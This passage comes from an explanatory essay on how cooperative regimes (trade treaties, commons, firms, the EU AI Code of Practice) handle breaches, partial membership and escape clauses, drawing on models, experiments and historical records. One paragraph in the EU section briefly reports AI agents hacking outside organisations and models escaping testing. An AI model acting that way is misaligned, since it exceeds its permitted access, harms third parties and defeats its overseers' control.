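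The disagreement arises from different limits on punishment. In Spagnolo's model, governments can add one punishment to another, but WTO members may withdraw concessions worth only as much as they lost from the breach. Under that limit, linking moves retaliation to another sector without making it larger. In Chisik and Onder's model, the two sides' tariffs do more harm when they fall in the same sector, so retaliating in the sector of the breach deters better. After a breach, though, both governments prefer retaliation in a different sector because it hurts them less, so they benefit from agreeing in advance to rule it out.

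Limiting retaliation to the sector of the breach is harder on countries with little market power. A small country that can't hurt a large one in that sector may have no useful response unless it can retaliate in another. In a 2004 dispute over American trade law, the WTO authorised eight parties to retaliate. Chisik and Onder report that the European Community, Canada, Japan and Mexico did so, while Brazil, Chile and India held back for fear of retribution.

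### Settled rules and contested ones

Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, studied a similar question in firms, which make informal promises to workers that no court will enforce. Under a bilateral arrangement, a worker withdraws effort only if the firm breaks its promise to that worker, while under a multilateral one, all workers withdraw effort if the firm breaks its promise to any of them. The firm then has more to lose from a single breach, so workers can rely on larger promises.

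But if demand falls and the firm has to lay off one of two workers, the multilateral arrangement requires it to persuade the other that it hasn't broken the deal. If the explanation fails, she leaves too. Levin finds that the multilateral arrangement is better only if the extra effort it produces is worth more than the expected losses from these misunderstandings. A valuable relationship with the remaining worker counts against linking the two agreements, since the firm would be risking that relationship to improve a weaker one.

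Clear communication may not solve the problem if the remaining worker can't check whether the layoff was necessary. She then has to leave some of the time, even after an honest explanation, because otherwise the firm could break its promises whenever it liked and claim it had to.

Hewlett-Packard and IBM had been known for job security for decades, and they faced widespread discontent when they had to lay people off in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Both then relied more on temporary workers, who had not been promised job security. Levin shows that a firm in this position needs at most two groups of workers, a stable group of only those it expects to keep and another of everyone it may have to let go.

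The owners on the lake could sort their rules in the same way. They will have to revise the catch limit as the stock changes, and will argue about it, so they should enforce it separately. Weighings are too often late for innocent reasons, so lateness should not trigger a linked penalty. The mesh rule and the closed season should produce fewer false alarms, which makes them better candidates for linking, provided that the mesh rule has enough spare deterrence to cover what the closed season lacks.

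With ten boats, the owners would again need a penalty that falls only on the offender. The penalty for one breach should leave the offender some of the benefits of membership, so that an owner who has fished in the closed season still has a reason to use a legal net.

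## Is it better to admit members who accept only some of the rules?

Linked enforcement works only on members who have accepted more than one rule. In the bay, an owner who had accepted only the closed season would have no benefits under the mesh rule to lose, so she would fish all year. But some owners would stay out rather than accept every rule, and they would then have no obligations to the others.

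### Ways to accept less than everything

A state can join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that a provision won't apply to it or will apply only in modified form. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows reservations unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. An owner on the lake might similarly ask to keep using one old net until it wears out, but she could hardly claim to have joined if she exempted herself from the catch limit, the closed season and the mesh rule.

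Some regimes divide their rules into chapters and let each party choose among them. Others set different duties for different members. The Montreal Protocol forbids reservations, yet it gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties decided together who would qualify, so a rich country that disliked the deadline couldn't pick the later one.

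With an escape clause, a member accepts the whole rule but may depart from it temporarily if it does so openly and compensates the others. Under trade law, for example, a government may temporarily raise a tariff to protect an industry that a surge in imports has seriously injured, and its trading partners can ask for concessions elsewhere in return.

### Why an escape clause can make a strict rule last

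Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled governments that set tariffs each year without knowing how hard their industries will press them for protection. A government can resist the pressure in most years, but occasionally the pressure is so strong that the government would rather abandon the agreement than keep its tariffs low. An escape clause lets it raise tariffs temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance, and cooperation continues.

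Suppose the owners in the bay have their usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, but in one season out of ten, one of them has a debt to pay. Breaking the closed season then gains her 20 points instead of the usual 2. Even grim trigger can't deter her, so cooperation lasts only until the first debt falls due, on average in the tenth season.

Now suppose that an owner may fish in the closed season if she announces it and pays her neighbour a set price. If the price is below 2 points, she will use the clause every season. If it is above about 17.5, she will break the agreement rather than pay, because future cooperation is worth only that much to her. Between those prices, she pays only when she has a debt, and cooperation never ends. A price of at least 3 also covers her neighbour's loss. Compared with having no agreement, cooperation is worth about 19.5 points to each owner with the clause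 and 10.3 without it.

A two-season suspension would also let her break the rule and come back. But it would hurt both owners, including the one who had done nothing wrong, whereas compensation only moves points from one owner to the other.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the price of using the clause discourages members from using it in ordinary years, so the regime only has to confirm that a member has paid, not judge whether the hardship is real. The clause also lets members agree to stricter rules. Without it, owners who expect to have debts might agree only to a closed season short enough for them to observe even in their worst year.

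An owner who uses the clause has not committed a breach, because the rule now requires her either to stay in harbour or to declare and pay. Her neighbour learns that she had a bad season and has little reason to think her an exploiter. If she poaches in secret when she could have used the clause, the evidence against her is much stronger. But the owners should make sure she can pay. Someone a week from bankruptcy may need to pay out of next season's quota.

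### Broad rules and deep ones

Suppose that each of the ten boats on the lake would land 100 tonnes a year without a catch limit. Six owners would accept a 30 percent cut, and the other four would accept no more than 10 percent. A 10 percent cut that everyone accepts spares 100 tonnes of fish a year. A 30 percent cut that only six accept spares 180 tonnes, if the other four carry on as before. If the six promise the larger cut and the four promise the smaller one, they spare 220 tonnes.

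Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between wide membership and demanding rules depends on holding every member to the same standard. If standards can differ, admitting a reluctant member need not weaken what the keen ones do. On the lake, this works only if the keen owners don't switch to the lighter promise. If two of the six switch, the owners spare 180 tonnes, no more than under the strict limit alone. If a third switches, they spare 160.

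Members may rarely break the rules of a regime that requires only what everybody will accept, but this does not show that the regime is successful. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* with a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. Because its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they will mostly comply with a treaty that requires little more than they would have done anyway, whether or not anyone enforces it.

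Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment can support a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

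Some evidence suggests that real treaties follow this pattern. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This doesn't prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, since governments that want to cooperate closely may also be more willing to accept penalties. Some scholars object that enforcement discourages states from joining, but Downs finds, from 21 environmental agreements, that it hinders expansion less than they contend.

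Both papers respond to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, whose best-known members are the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes. In its view, few breaches are deliberate. Most happen because a treaty is ambiguous, a state lacks the capacity to comply, or social and economic conditions change in ways its government can't control. A government with no inspectors can't meet a pollution limit, however severely other members threaten it. The Chayeses therefore recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They also warn that retaliating over a minor breach may set off a long series of retaliations.

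The two schools disagree more about future rules than about existing breaches. The orchestra story shows why we can infer little from a good record under easy rules about compliance with harder ones, but it doesn't show that existing breaches are deliberate. An owner who can't afford legal nets needs a loan or another year to buy them, and a penalty won't help her, whereas an owner who can earn a season's income in one night of poaching needs a deterrent. Giving members different duties would suit the first owner but reward the second for being tempted to poach.

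### From optional codes to a single undertaking

Governments have tried both partial and full acceptance of the rules in world trade. The Tokyo Round of negotiations, which ended in 1979, produced optional codes on subjects such as subsidies and dumping, and many developing countries signed few or none of them. From 1995, the WTO's single undertaking required members to accept almost all of its agreements together. Countries that would have refused the rules on intellectual property accepted them as part of a bargain that also covered farm goods and textiles.

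A package this large is hard to negotiate again. Governments began the Doha Round in 2001 on the same principle and never concluded it as a whole.

The few WTO agreements that stayed optional are called plurilateral. Signatories to the one on government procurement open public contracts to each other. Fewer than a third of WTO members have joined, and the rest have no right to the contracts, so the signatories can go ahead without them.

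Going ahead without some members is harder when those left out still share the benefits. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the participants cut tariffs on computers and similar goods for every WTO member, including those that promised nothing in return. They therefore made the cuts conditional on participants covering about 90 percent of world trade in those products. The owners on the lake would need a similar condition for an optional catch limit, since every boat can catch the fish that signatories leave.

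### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice?

AI developers have faced this choice over the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on every provider of these models. Providers can voluntarily use the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks.

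The Commission's list in September 2026 named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Company | Chapters signed | How it must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others | All three | By following the Code |
| xAI | Safety and security | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | By other means throughout |

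The European Commission had listed 28 full signatories in April. The shorter list doesn't show whether the missing companies withdrew or left for some other reason.

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXSI, supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Refusing to sign did not free it from the Act's duties. Nor does publishing a model's weights free a company from them if the model poses systemic risks, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out.

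How the European Commission checks on a company depends partly on what the company has signed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials concentrate on whether signatories are following the Code. A company that hasn't signed has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the signatories' easier treatment only for that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

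These differences began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its AI Office can now take measures ranging from demanding documents to having a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Code has thus become a standard for judging even Meta.

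OpenAI and Anthropic signed everything, but the Commission has still been questioning both about AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Formal investigations could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the Commission will treat full signatories more leniently than it would treat xAI or Meta for a similar incident.

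So far the Commission has mostly followed the managerial approach. It said it would not necessarily treat a company's delay in implementing the Code after signing as a breach of its commitments, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter calling for more enforcement. Its signers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to verify these claims and use its full range of penalties.

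A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time but would still have to obey the Act, whereas a country that left Barrett's environmental treaty was free to pollute. The Act also makes partial entry much safer. xAI rejected the Code's copyright chapter but still has copyright duties. In a purely voluntary regime, the same choice would have left it with no commitment on copyright.

### What a partial signature is worth

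xAI's complaints suggest that it might have signed nothing if it had been forced to choose between the whole Code and none of it. Partial entry may therefore have gained the Commission a clearer view of one more developer's safety work. The price is that outsiders may give a company credit for more than it promised. The Commission's list avoids this by setting out xAI's position separately, but the summary of Bertuzzi's report simply named xAI among the companies that had "signed on", next to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

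The same thing could happen on the lake if buyers paid more for fish from members' boats. An owner who had agreed only to weigh her catch would earn the higher price for almost no effort, much as some low-performing firms have joined industry schemes to benefit from their reputation. Owners who stayed in harbour throughout the closed season might then doubt that it was worth doing. Publishing which rules each member has accepted would help, if buyers read the list.

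Compliance records also become harder to compare. If members can decline the rules they expect to break, most will have clean records. An owner who accepted all four rules and weighed her catch late twice may have done far more for the lake than one who accepted only the weighing rule and never broke it.

A member who was free to decline a rule has less excuse for breaking it. If an owner could have declined the closed season, or paid for a one-year exemption, but accepted it and then poached at night, the other members can reasonably respond more severely. They have a weaker case for a severe response to an owner who had to accept the mesh rule to join and couldn't yet afford new nets, because they could have foreseen that breach when they admitted her.

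## What happened in experiments that let people expel or penalise rule-breakers?

Owners judging a neighbour's breach may be angrier or more generous than they should be under the theory of repeated games. To study how people respond to breaches, economists have paid volunteers small sums to play cooperation games. In some experiments an accident could look like cheating, and in others the players could fine one another or vote someone out.

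### The benefit of the doubt

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In most games, the computer sometimes reversed a player's intended move, and in the main versions it reversed one move in eight. Players knew when their own move had been changed, but not whether a partner who cheated had meant to.

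Cooperating cost a player 2 points, about 7 US cents, and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When the partner gained only 3, purely self-interested players had no way to sustain cooperation, and people cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. In the other three versions they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent.

In those three versions, players whose partner defected for the first time cooperated again in the next round about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers removed the errors from the version with the largest benefit, players did so only 42 percent of the time. Many players said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident.

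Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used. In the three versions where cooperation was sustainable, about 60 percent used lenient strategies, retaliating only after a second or third defection. The share using forgiving strategies, in which players return to cooperation after a punishment, rose from 29 to 57 percent as the benefit of cooperation increased. Only 4 to 11 percent used grim trigger.

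The researchers then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that people actually used.

| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 4 | Partner gains 5 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheat | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Stop for good after two bad rounds in a row | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
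| Stop for good after three bad rounds in a row | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate once after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

Grim trigger did badly wherever cooperation was worthwhile, because accidents were common. The computer reversed at least one of the two players' moves in 23 percent of rounds, so two players using grim trigger who meant to cooperate would stop cooperating for good after about four rounds on average. If they stopped only after two consecutive rounds with a defection, cooperation would last about 22 rounds, much longer than most games.

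Permanent punishment could therefore do well if players waited for more than one defection before imposing it. But the games were too short to show much about the value of forgiveness, because a player who never forgave often had only a few rounds left to keep punishing.

Every lenient strategy earned less than grim trigger when the benefit to the partner was only 3 points, and always cheating earned the most. In the two versions with the largest benefits, a player could have earned slightly more than everyone else by cheating in the first round and then retaliating only after two defections in a row. Hardly anyone seems to have tried this, but a company or government that had years to study its partners might well discover that they always overlook a first breach.

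People were, if anything, more lenient when the computer reversed only one move in sixteen. This surprised Fudenberg and colleagues, since a defection is better evidence of bad intent when accidents are rare. One possible explanation is that uncooperative strategies were also less common, making up 11 percent of play at the lower error rate and 23 percent at the higher one. On those figures, about two-thirds of first-round defections were deliberate in both versions.

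FORRT's replication database lists one repeat of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

In games without errors, grim trigger is more popular but still far from universal. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people specify their strategies, and most chose always cheating, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. This reveals more than their moves alone, because two players who cooperate throughout never show how they would have responded to a breach.

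How often players use each strategy depends heavily on the payoffs and the expected length of the game. Fudenberg and colleagues re-estimated the strategies used in eight earlier error-free games, six of them from a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Across the eight games, always cheating accounted for 0 to 91 percent of play, tit-for-tat for 6 to 55 percent, and grim trigger for 0 to 21 percent.

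Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, doubt that people follow such fixed plans. They reanalysed 12 experiments and found one group of habitual defectors and two groups of cooperators, who differed in how readily they cooperated in the first round. Both cooperative groups played "semi-grim" strategies, in which a breach makes a player less likely to cooperate next time but doesn't rule it out. If this is right, an estimate of how many people "use grim trigger" may exaggerate how many would never forgive.

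### Voting people out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups expel a member and continue without them.

In one experiment, 128 students played games of 15 periods in groups of 16. In each period, every student received 10 experimental dollars, worth 35 US cents, and decided how much to contribute to the group. Each dollar contributed paid 20 experimental cents to every member, so the group received $3.20 but the contributor got only 20 cents back.

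In some games, members saw what everyone had contributed and could then vote to expel people. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group with half the income and no way to return. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid about one US cent.

| Game | Contributions in period 1 | Contributions around period 12 | Average number expelled, out of 16 |
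|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | under 20% | none |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game in a row | 95% | 100% | 1.25 |

The threat of expulsion raised contributions from the first period, before any group had expelled anyone. The groups also earned more on average when they could expel members, even counting the people they had expelled.

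This is strong evidence that expulsion can sustain cooperation, but the groups had no rule that one breach meant expulsion. They also had no rule about how much to contribute, so members judged one another by comparison. Everyone they expelled was the lowest contributor or, when they expelled several people at once, the next lowest. Most of those people had contributed something that period, and those who did gave an average of about 6 of their 10 dollars. On the lake, this would be like expelling the owner who complied least, even if she had kept most of the rules.

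The votes also served as warnings, which gave members a milder penalty than expulsion, the only official one. Everyone could see how many votes each member had received, and those who received some but were not expelled usually contributed more in the next period. The increase was larger if the group had just expelled someone else. Members who contributed little tended to cast more votes against low contributors than generous members did, so the votes may not have come mainly from indignant cooperators.

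A small group loses more by expelling a low contributor, because each member could provide a large share of the total. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested expulsion with 96 students in groups of six. Each group played ten periods with permanent expulsion and ten without, and half the groups played the expulsion game first. Each token contributed paid 0.6 tokens to every member. With full contributions, each member earned 36 tokens a period in a group of six and 30 in a group of five. Expelled members received 10 tokens a period and took no further part.

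Contributions fell sharply in groups that could not expel members, but where expulsion was allowed, the remaining members soon contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens, or about 70 percent of what the original six could have given. When the group averages included expelled members, the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students in achieving this cooperation. Nine of them lost their place after the first period, before they could have learned what the others expected. Some may have been exploiters, but others may have guessed wrong about how much to give. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, groups that played the expulsion game twice expelled about half as many people the second time, which suggests that experience helped members avoid expulsion. A newcomer on the lake might likewise need a warning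 more than an expulsion.

Neither experiment let expelled people return, so neither can show whether suspension would have worked as well. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by David Masclet that comes closer to testing this. A single vote could exclude someone for one period from a second game that represented social life at work. Contributions to the first game rose despite the short exclusion.

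In both expulsion experiments, members also knew exactly what everyone had contributed and that each amount was deliberate. Expelling the lowest contributor would be much harder to justify if the computer had changed one contribution in eight, as it changed moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments therefore support the threat of expulsion when there is no risk of expelling innocent people, which is the main objection to it.

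An outcast in these experiments could do no further damage to the group, unlike an expelled owner who keeps fishing. In Maier-Rigaud and colleagues' game, for example, outcasts lost all access to what the others produced. Nobody outside the experiment suffered either, whereas an expelled owner's crew may lose their jobs. The sums were also small. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, a student expelled after the first period of an otherwise fully cooperative game gave up about $13 in all. People may vote more carefully when they are taking away a neighbour's living, and the neighbour may fight harder to stay.

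### When the threat runs out

In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, groups could not vote to expel anyone after the fifteenth and final period, and contributions dropped sharply in that period. Many people who had been giving almost everything stopped once they could no longer be expelled. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues also saw contributions fall near the end.

A good record under threat of expulsion may therefore be a poor guide to how a member would behave without it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that the threat partly replaced trust, since other experimenters had found that contributions fell much less at the end in groups whose members could talk. But when groups began a second game with expulsion, they returned to high contributions almost immediately.

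The owners on the lake have no agreed last season, so they need not expect cooperation to collapse across the group. An owner who is about to sell her boat is closer to the students' position, and the others would do better to hold a deposit and return it if she leaves with a clean record.

In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, groups had only one chance to expel people, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some groups could also vote after the tenth round to punish the members who remained. The prospect of that second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. A regime that relies on a rare vote to expel may need a smaller penalty for the members who stay.

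### Small fines and rising penalties

*Institutions influence preferences* (2008) analyses an experiment in which people shared a common resource and could vote on whether to fine overuse. Even low fines deterred overuse surprisingly well. When people voted against a fine, cooperation rose at first and then gradually declined.

The paper explains both results with a model in which people care about the group's norm but also respond in kind to others. After rejecting a fine, they cooperate because they have accepted the norm as their own. Then someone takes too much, perhaps by accident, others take more in response, and cooperation breaks down. In the model, a low fine keeps cooperation stable by preventing this escalation. If the owners responded in the same way, even a modest fine for the poacher could help keep the other nine from going out the following night.

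Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, let participants who shared a resource penalise one another. In some groups the penalty rose with the offender's history of breaches, as Ostrom recommended, and in others it was strict. The graduated penalties were more effective in the long term.

The experiment also compared groups that chose their type of penalty with groups that had one imposed on them. The results only partly supported the idea that members cooperate more under a system they chose because they see it as more legitimate. The owners therefore have some reason to prefer a rising scale of penalties to a uniformly strict one, and a weaker reason to think that voting for it will make it work better. Both systems penalised members within the group, so the experiment did not test whether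 either would work better than expulsion.

Researchers have used several models to try to explain why graduated penalties might be better. Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee give one answer in the title of their 2013 paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. To see why differences could matter, suppose that a fine of 2 points would deter nine of the owners but it would take 6 to deter the tenth. The tenth would keep poaching under a flat fine of 2, but a flat fine of 6 would be needlessly harsh on any of the others whom the warden recorded by mistake. If the fine starts at 2 and rises to 6, most honest owners recorded by mistake lose only 2 points, and the tenth owner still has a reason to stop. If all ten were alike, a flat fine of the right size would work just as well.

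In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) simulated a common-resource game in which players learned by trying out different actions and a planner searched for the best rules to govern them. The planner, too, arrived at graduated sanctions, which the researchers had not built in as the answer.

In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013), Shimao and Nakamaru simulated 2,500 players who contributed to a public good in groups of four and could then punish anyone who gave too little. Strict punishment was severe for contributions below a certain level and close to zero above it. Graduated punishment grew steadily as the contribution fell, but it took no account of earlier offences, so the study covers sanctions that rise with the size of a breach and not those that rise with repetition. Graduated punishment produced more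 cooperation when players met at random, but strict punishment produced more when they always met the same neighbours.

This result may depend on how strategies spread in the model, so it may not be an argument for strictness, even though most regimes have a stable membership. Players with low scores were more likely to die, and a neighbour's offspring then took the empty place. A player could therefore benefit from harming her neighbours, for example by punishing them harshly, even if this also lowered her own score. The owners would not want to choose a penalty on the grounds that it helped one of them take over a ruined neighbour's berth.

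## What do commons, treaties and industry associations do with a member in breach?

Farmers who share a canal may have to deal with an offending neighbour for the rest of their lives, unlike students in an experiment, who go home after an hour or two. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) argues that lasting communities usually respond mildly to a first breach. Part of her evidence comes from two surviving books of fines, for 1443 and 1486, kept by the irrigators of Castellón in eastern Spain.

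### Pennies, sake and confiscated horses

Castellón had about 1,000 households, and its irrigators received 441 fines in one year and 499 in another. Some had stolen water or taken it out of turn, while others had flooded a road or a neighbour's field. The rules allowed heavy fines, but farmers usually paid a few pennies. The amount depended on how serious the offence was, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once that year.

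Ostrom estimates that farmers in Castellón had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and guards recorded about 200 thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers passed up about 97 percent of their opportunities to steal. But the opportunities arose every two weeks, so about a third of the farmers would have encountered a guard in any year. If a single recorded breach had ended a farmer's right to water, Castellón could have lost up to a third of its irrigators in the first year.

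A third of each fine went to the accuser, but fines were so low that farmers had little to gain by inventing offences. One quarrelsome man made five accusations of theft in 1486 and faced thirteen himself, but such cases were very rare.

Ostrom, drawing on Margaret McKean's research into three Japanese villages, describes how villagers in Japan shared mountain land that supplied timber, thatch and animal fodder. They closed the land except on set days, and in many villages "detectives" patrolled it on horseback. A detective who caught an occasional offender could quietly demand cash and sake, and keep both. The village also took the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. The fine ranged from very low to very high, depending on the seriousness of the offence and how readily he made amends. In the worst cases the villages could ostracise and finally banish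 an offender, but they did so only occasionally.

One former detective told McKean that he once found thirty people cutting poles on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to hold up their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. If a single breach had meant expulsion, the village would have had to banish all thirty over what may have been the headman's mistake.

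The irrigation societies of the northern Philippines, called *zanjeras*, had harsher penalties available, as their by-laws usually let them suspend or expel a member and confiscate the land. Landless families competed fiercely for plots, so a society could easily replace an expelled member within weeks, whereas Uurguu's tribe lost meat by driving him away. In one federation of nine societies, members had to rebuild a dam of bamboo, leaves and sand that the river destroyed every year, sometimes three or four times. Each working member owed about 39 days of labour a year and missed about two of them. Five of the nine societies collected every fine for absence, and only one had serious trouble collecting them.

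Ostrom's explanation for the low fines is that most farmers keep the rules as long as they think most others do. A farmer who is caught learns that the guards will probably also catch anyone who tries to steal water from him, so even a small fine gives him a reason to comply next time. A large fine on someone who broke a rule in a desperate week may only make him resentful. She expects the penalties to rise if a farmer keeps offending, since repeated breaches threaten everyone's confidence in the rules.

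Ostrom writes that she had never observed grim trigger in the field or read of a case in which people behaved that way. In one Japanese village, for example, nearly everyone sneaked onto the commons at night to cut forbidden trees during the depression of the 1930s. The inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the trouble would pass, and the offenders tried to take no more than they needed.

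The villagers were much less tolerant when a single breach could ruin everyone. In a severe drought, farmers in the village of Shiwa were strongly tempted to cut the dikes and take water, so all the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled together every night until the emergency was over. Like the dirty net in the lake, a cut dike was so harmful that members needed complete compliance. Shiwa tried to get it by watching everyone, since expelling the culprit afterwards would not have restored the water.

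### Do graduated sanctions explain why these groups lasted?

Ostrom chose these cases because they had endured. They show that a community can last for centuries with mild first penalties, but communities that collapsed may have had them too.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies of shared forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, including failures. In 36 cases, the evidence showed both whether the community had graduated sanctions and whether it had managed its resource successfully.

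| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions** | 13 | 7 |
| **No graduated sanctions** | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those without them. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence against expulsion, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had no penalties at all. Well-run communities may also have had several good arrangements, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

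Success was more strongly associated with who did the monitoring. Where the monitors were users of the resource or accountable to users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 where they were neither. For the owners on the lake, who employs the warden may matter more than the scale of fines.

Written penalties may also have little effect if they aren't applied. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra whose rules all included graduated sanctions. Only the community that strictly applied them managed its forest successfully. Some critics doubt that close communities need formal sanctions at all. Frances Cleaver found that people in a district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus about water, and that the village with the best record was also notable for its church groups, savings clubs and parties.

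*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), a study of the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, presents a more direct challenge. More than half the rules in the Dutch and Spanish commons came with no penalty. In England, where manorial courts made the rules and commoners had less say, 79 percent carried one. Graduated sanctions were rare everywhere, with a share of 7 percent in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and zero in England.

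The Dutch examples follow Ostrom's pattern. In 1621 the commoners of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers for each sheep above a person's allowance, double that for a second offence, and a sum to be decided for a third. In Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for collecting manure was 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second and 12 from then on. A farmer in Coevorden who put unbranded animals on the common paid a fine. If he ignored a warning for eight days, he paid a second fine, and after another warning he lost those animals, but no others.

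The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because De Moor and colleagues counted written rules, while the guards at Castellón charged pennies under rules that allowed much more. A flat fine in a rule book may have been the maximum, with a first offender paying a fraction of it. Still, the Dutch and Spanish commons lasted for centuries with many rules that carried no formal penalty, so graduated sanctions can't be essential to survival. De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners who make their own rules understand the reasons for them and feel more responsible for keeping them.

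### What treaty law does after one breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for states that have not agreed on rules of their own. Under Article 60, a party may respond to a breach by ending or suspending the treaty only if the breach is "material". A breach is material if the offender has repudiated the treaty without legal grounds or violated a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may then invoke the breach as grounds to end it. If it has more, the possible responses depend on who is responding.

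| Who responds | What they may do |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, if they agree unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part, either with the offender alone or for everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty, wholly or in part, between itself and the offender |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty, wholly or in part, for itself |

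The last row suits treaties such as disarmament agreements, where one party that secretly rearms leaves all the others exposed. None of the responses is automatic, and a state that wants to use one normally has to notify the other parties and give them three months to object. Under Article 60, a state also may not suspend humanitarian rules that protect people, such as prisoners of war, on the grounds that its enemy broke them first.

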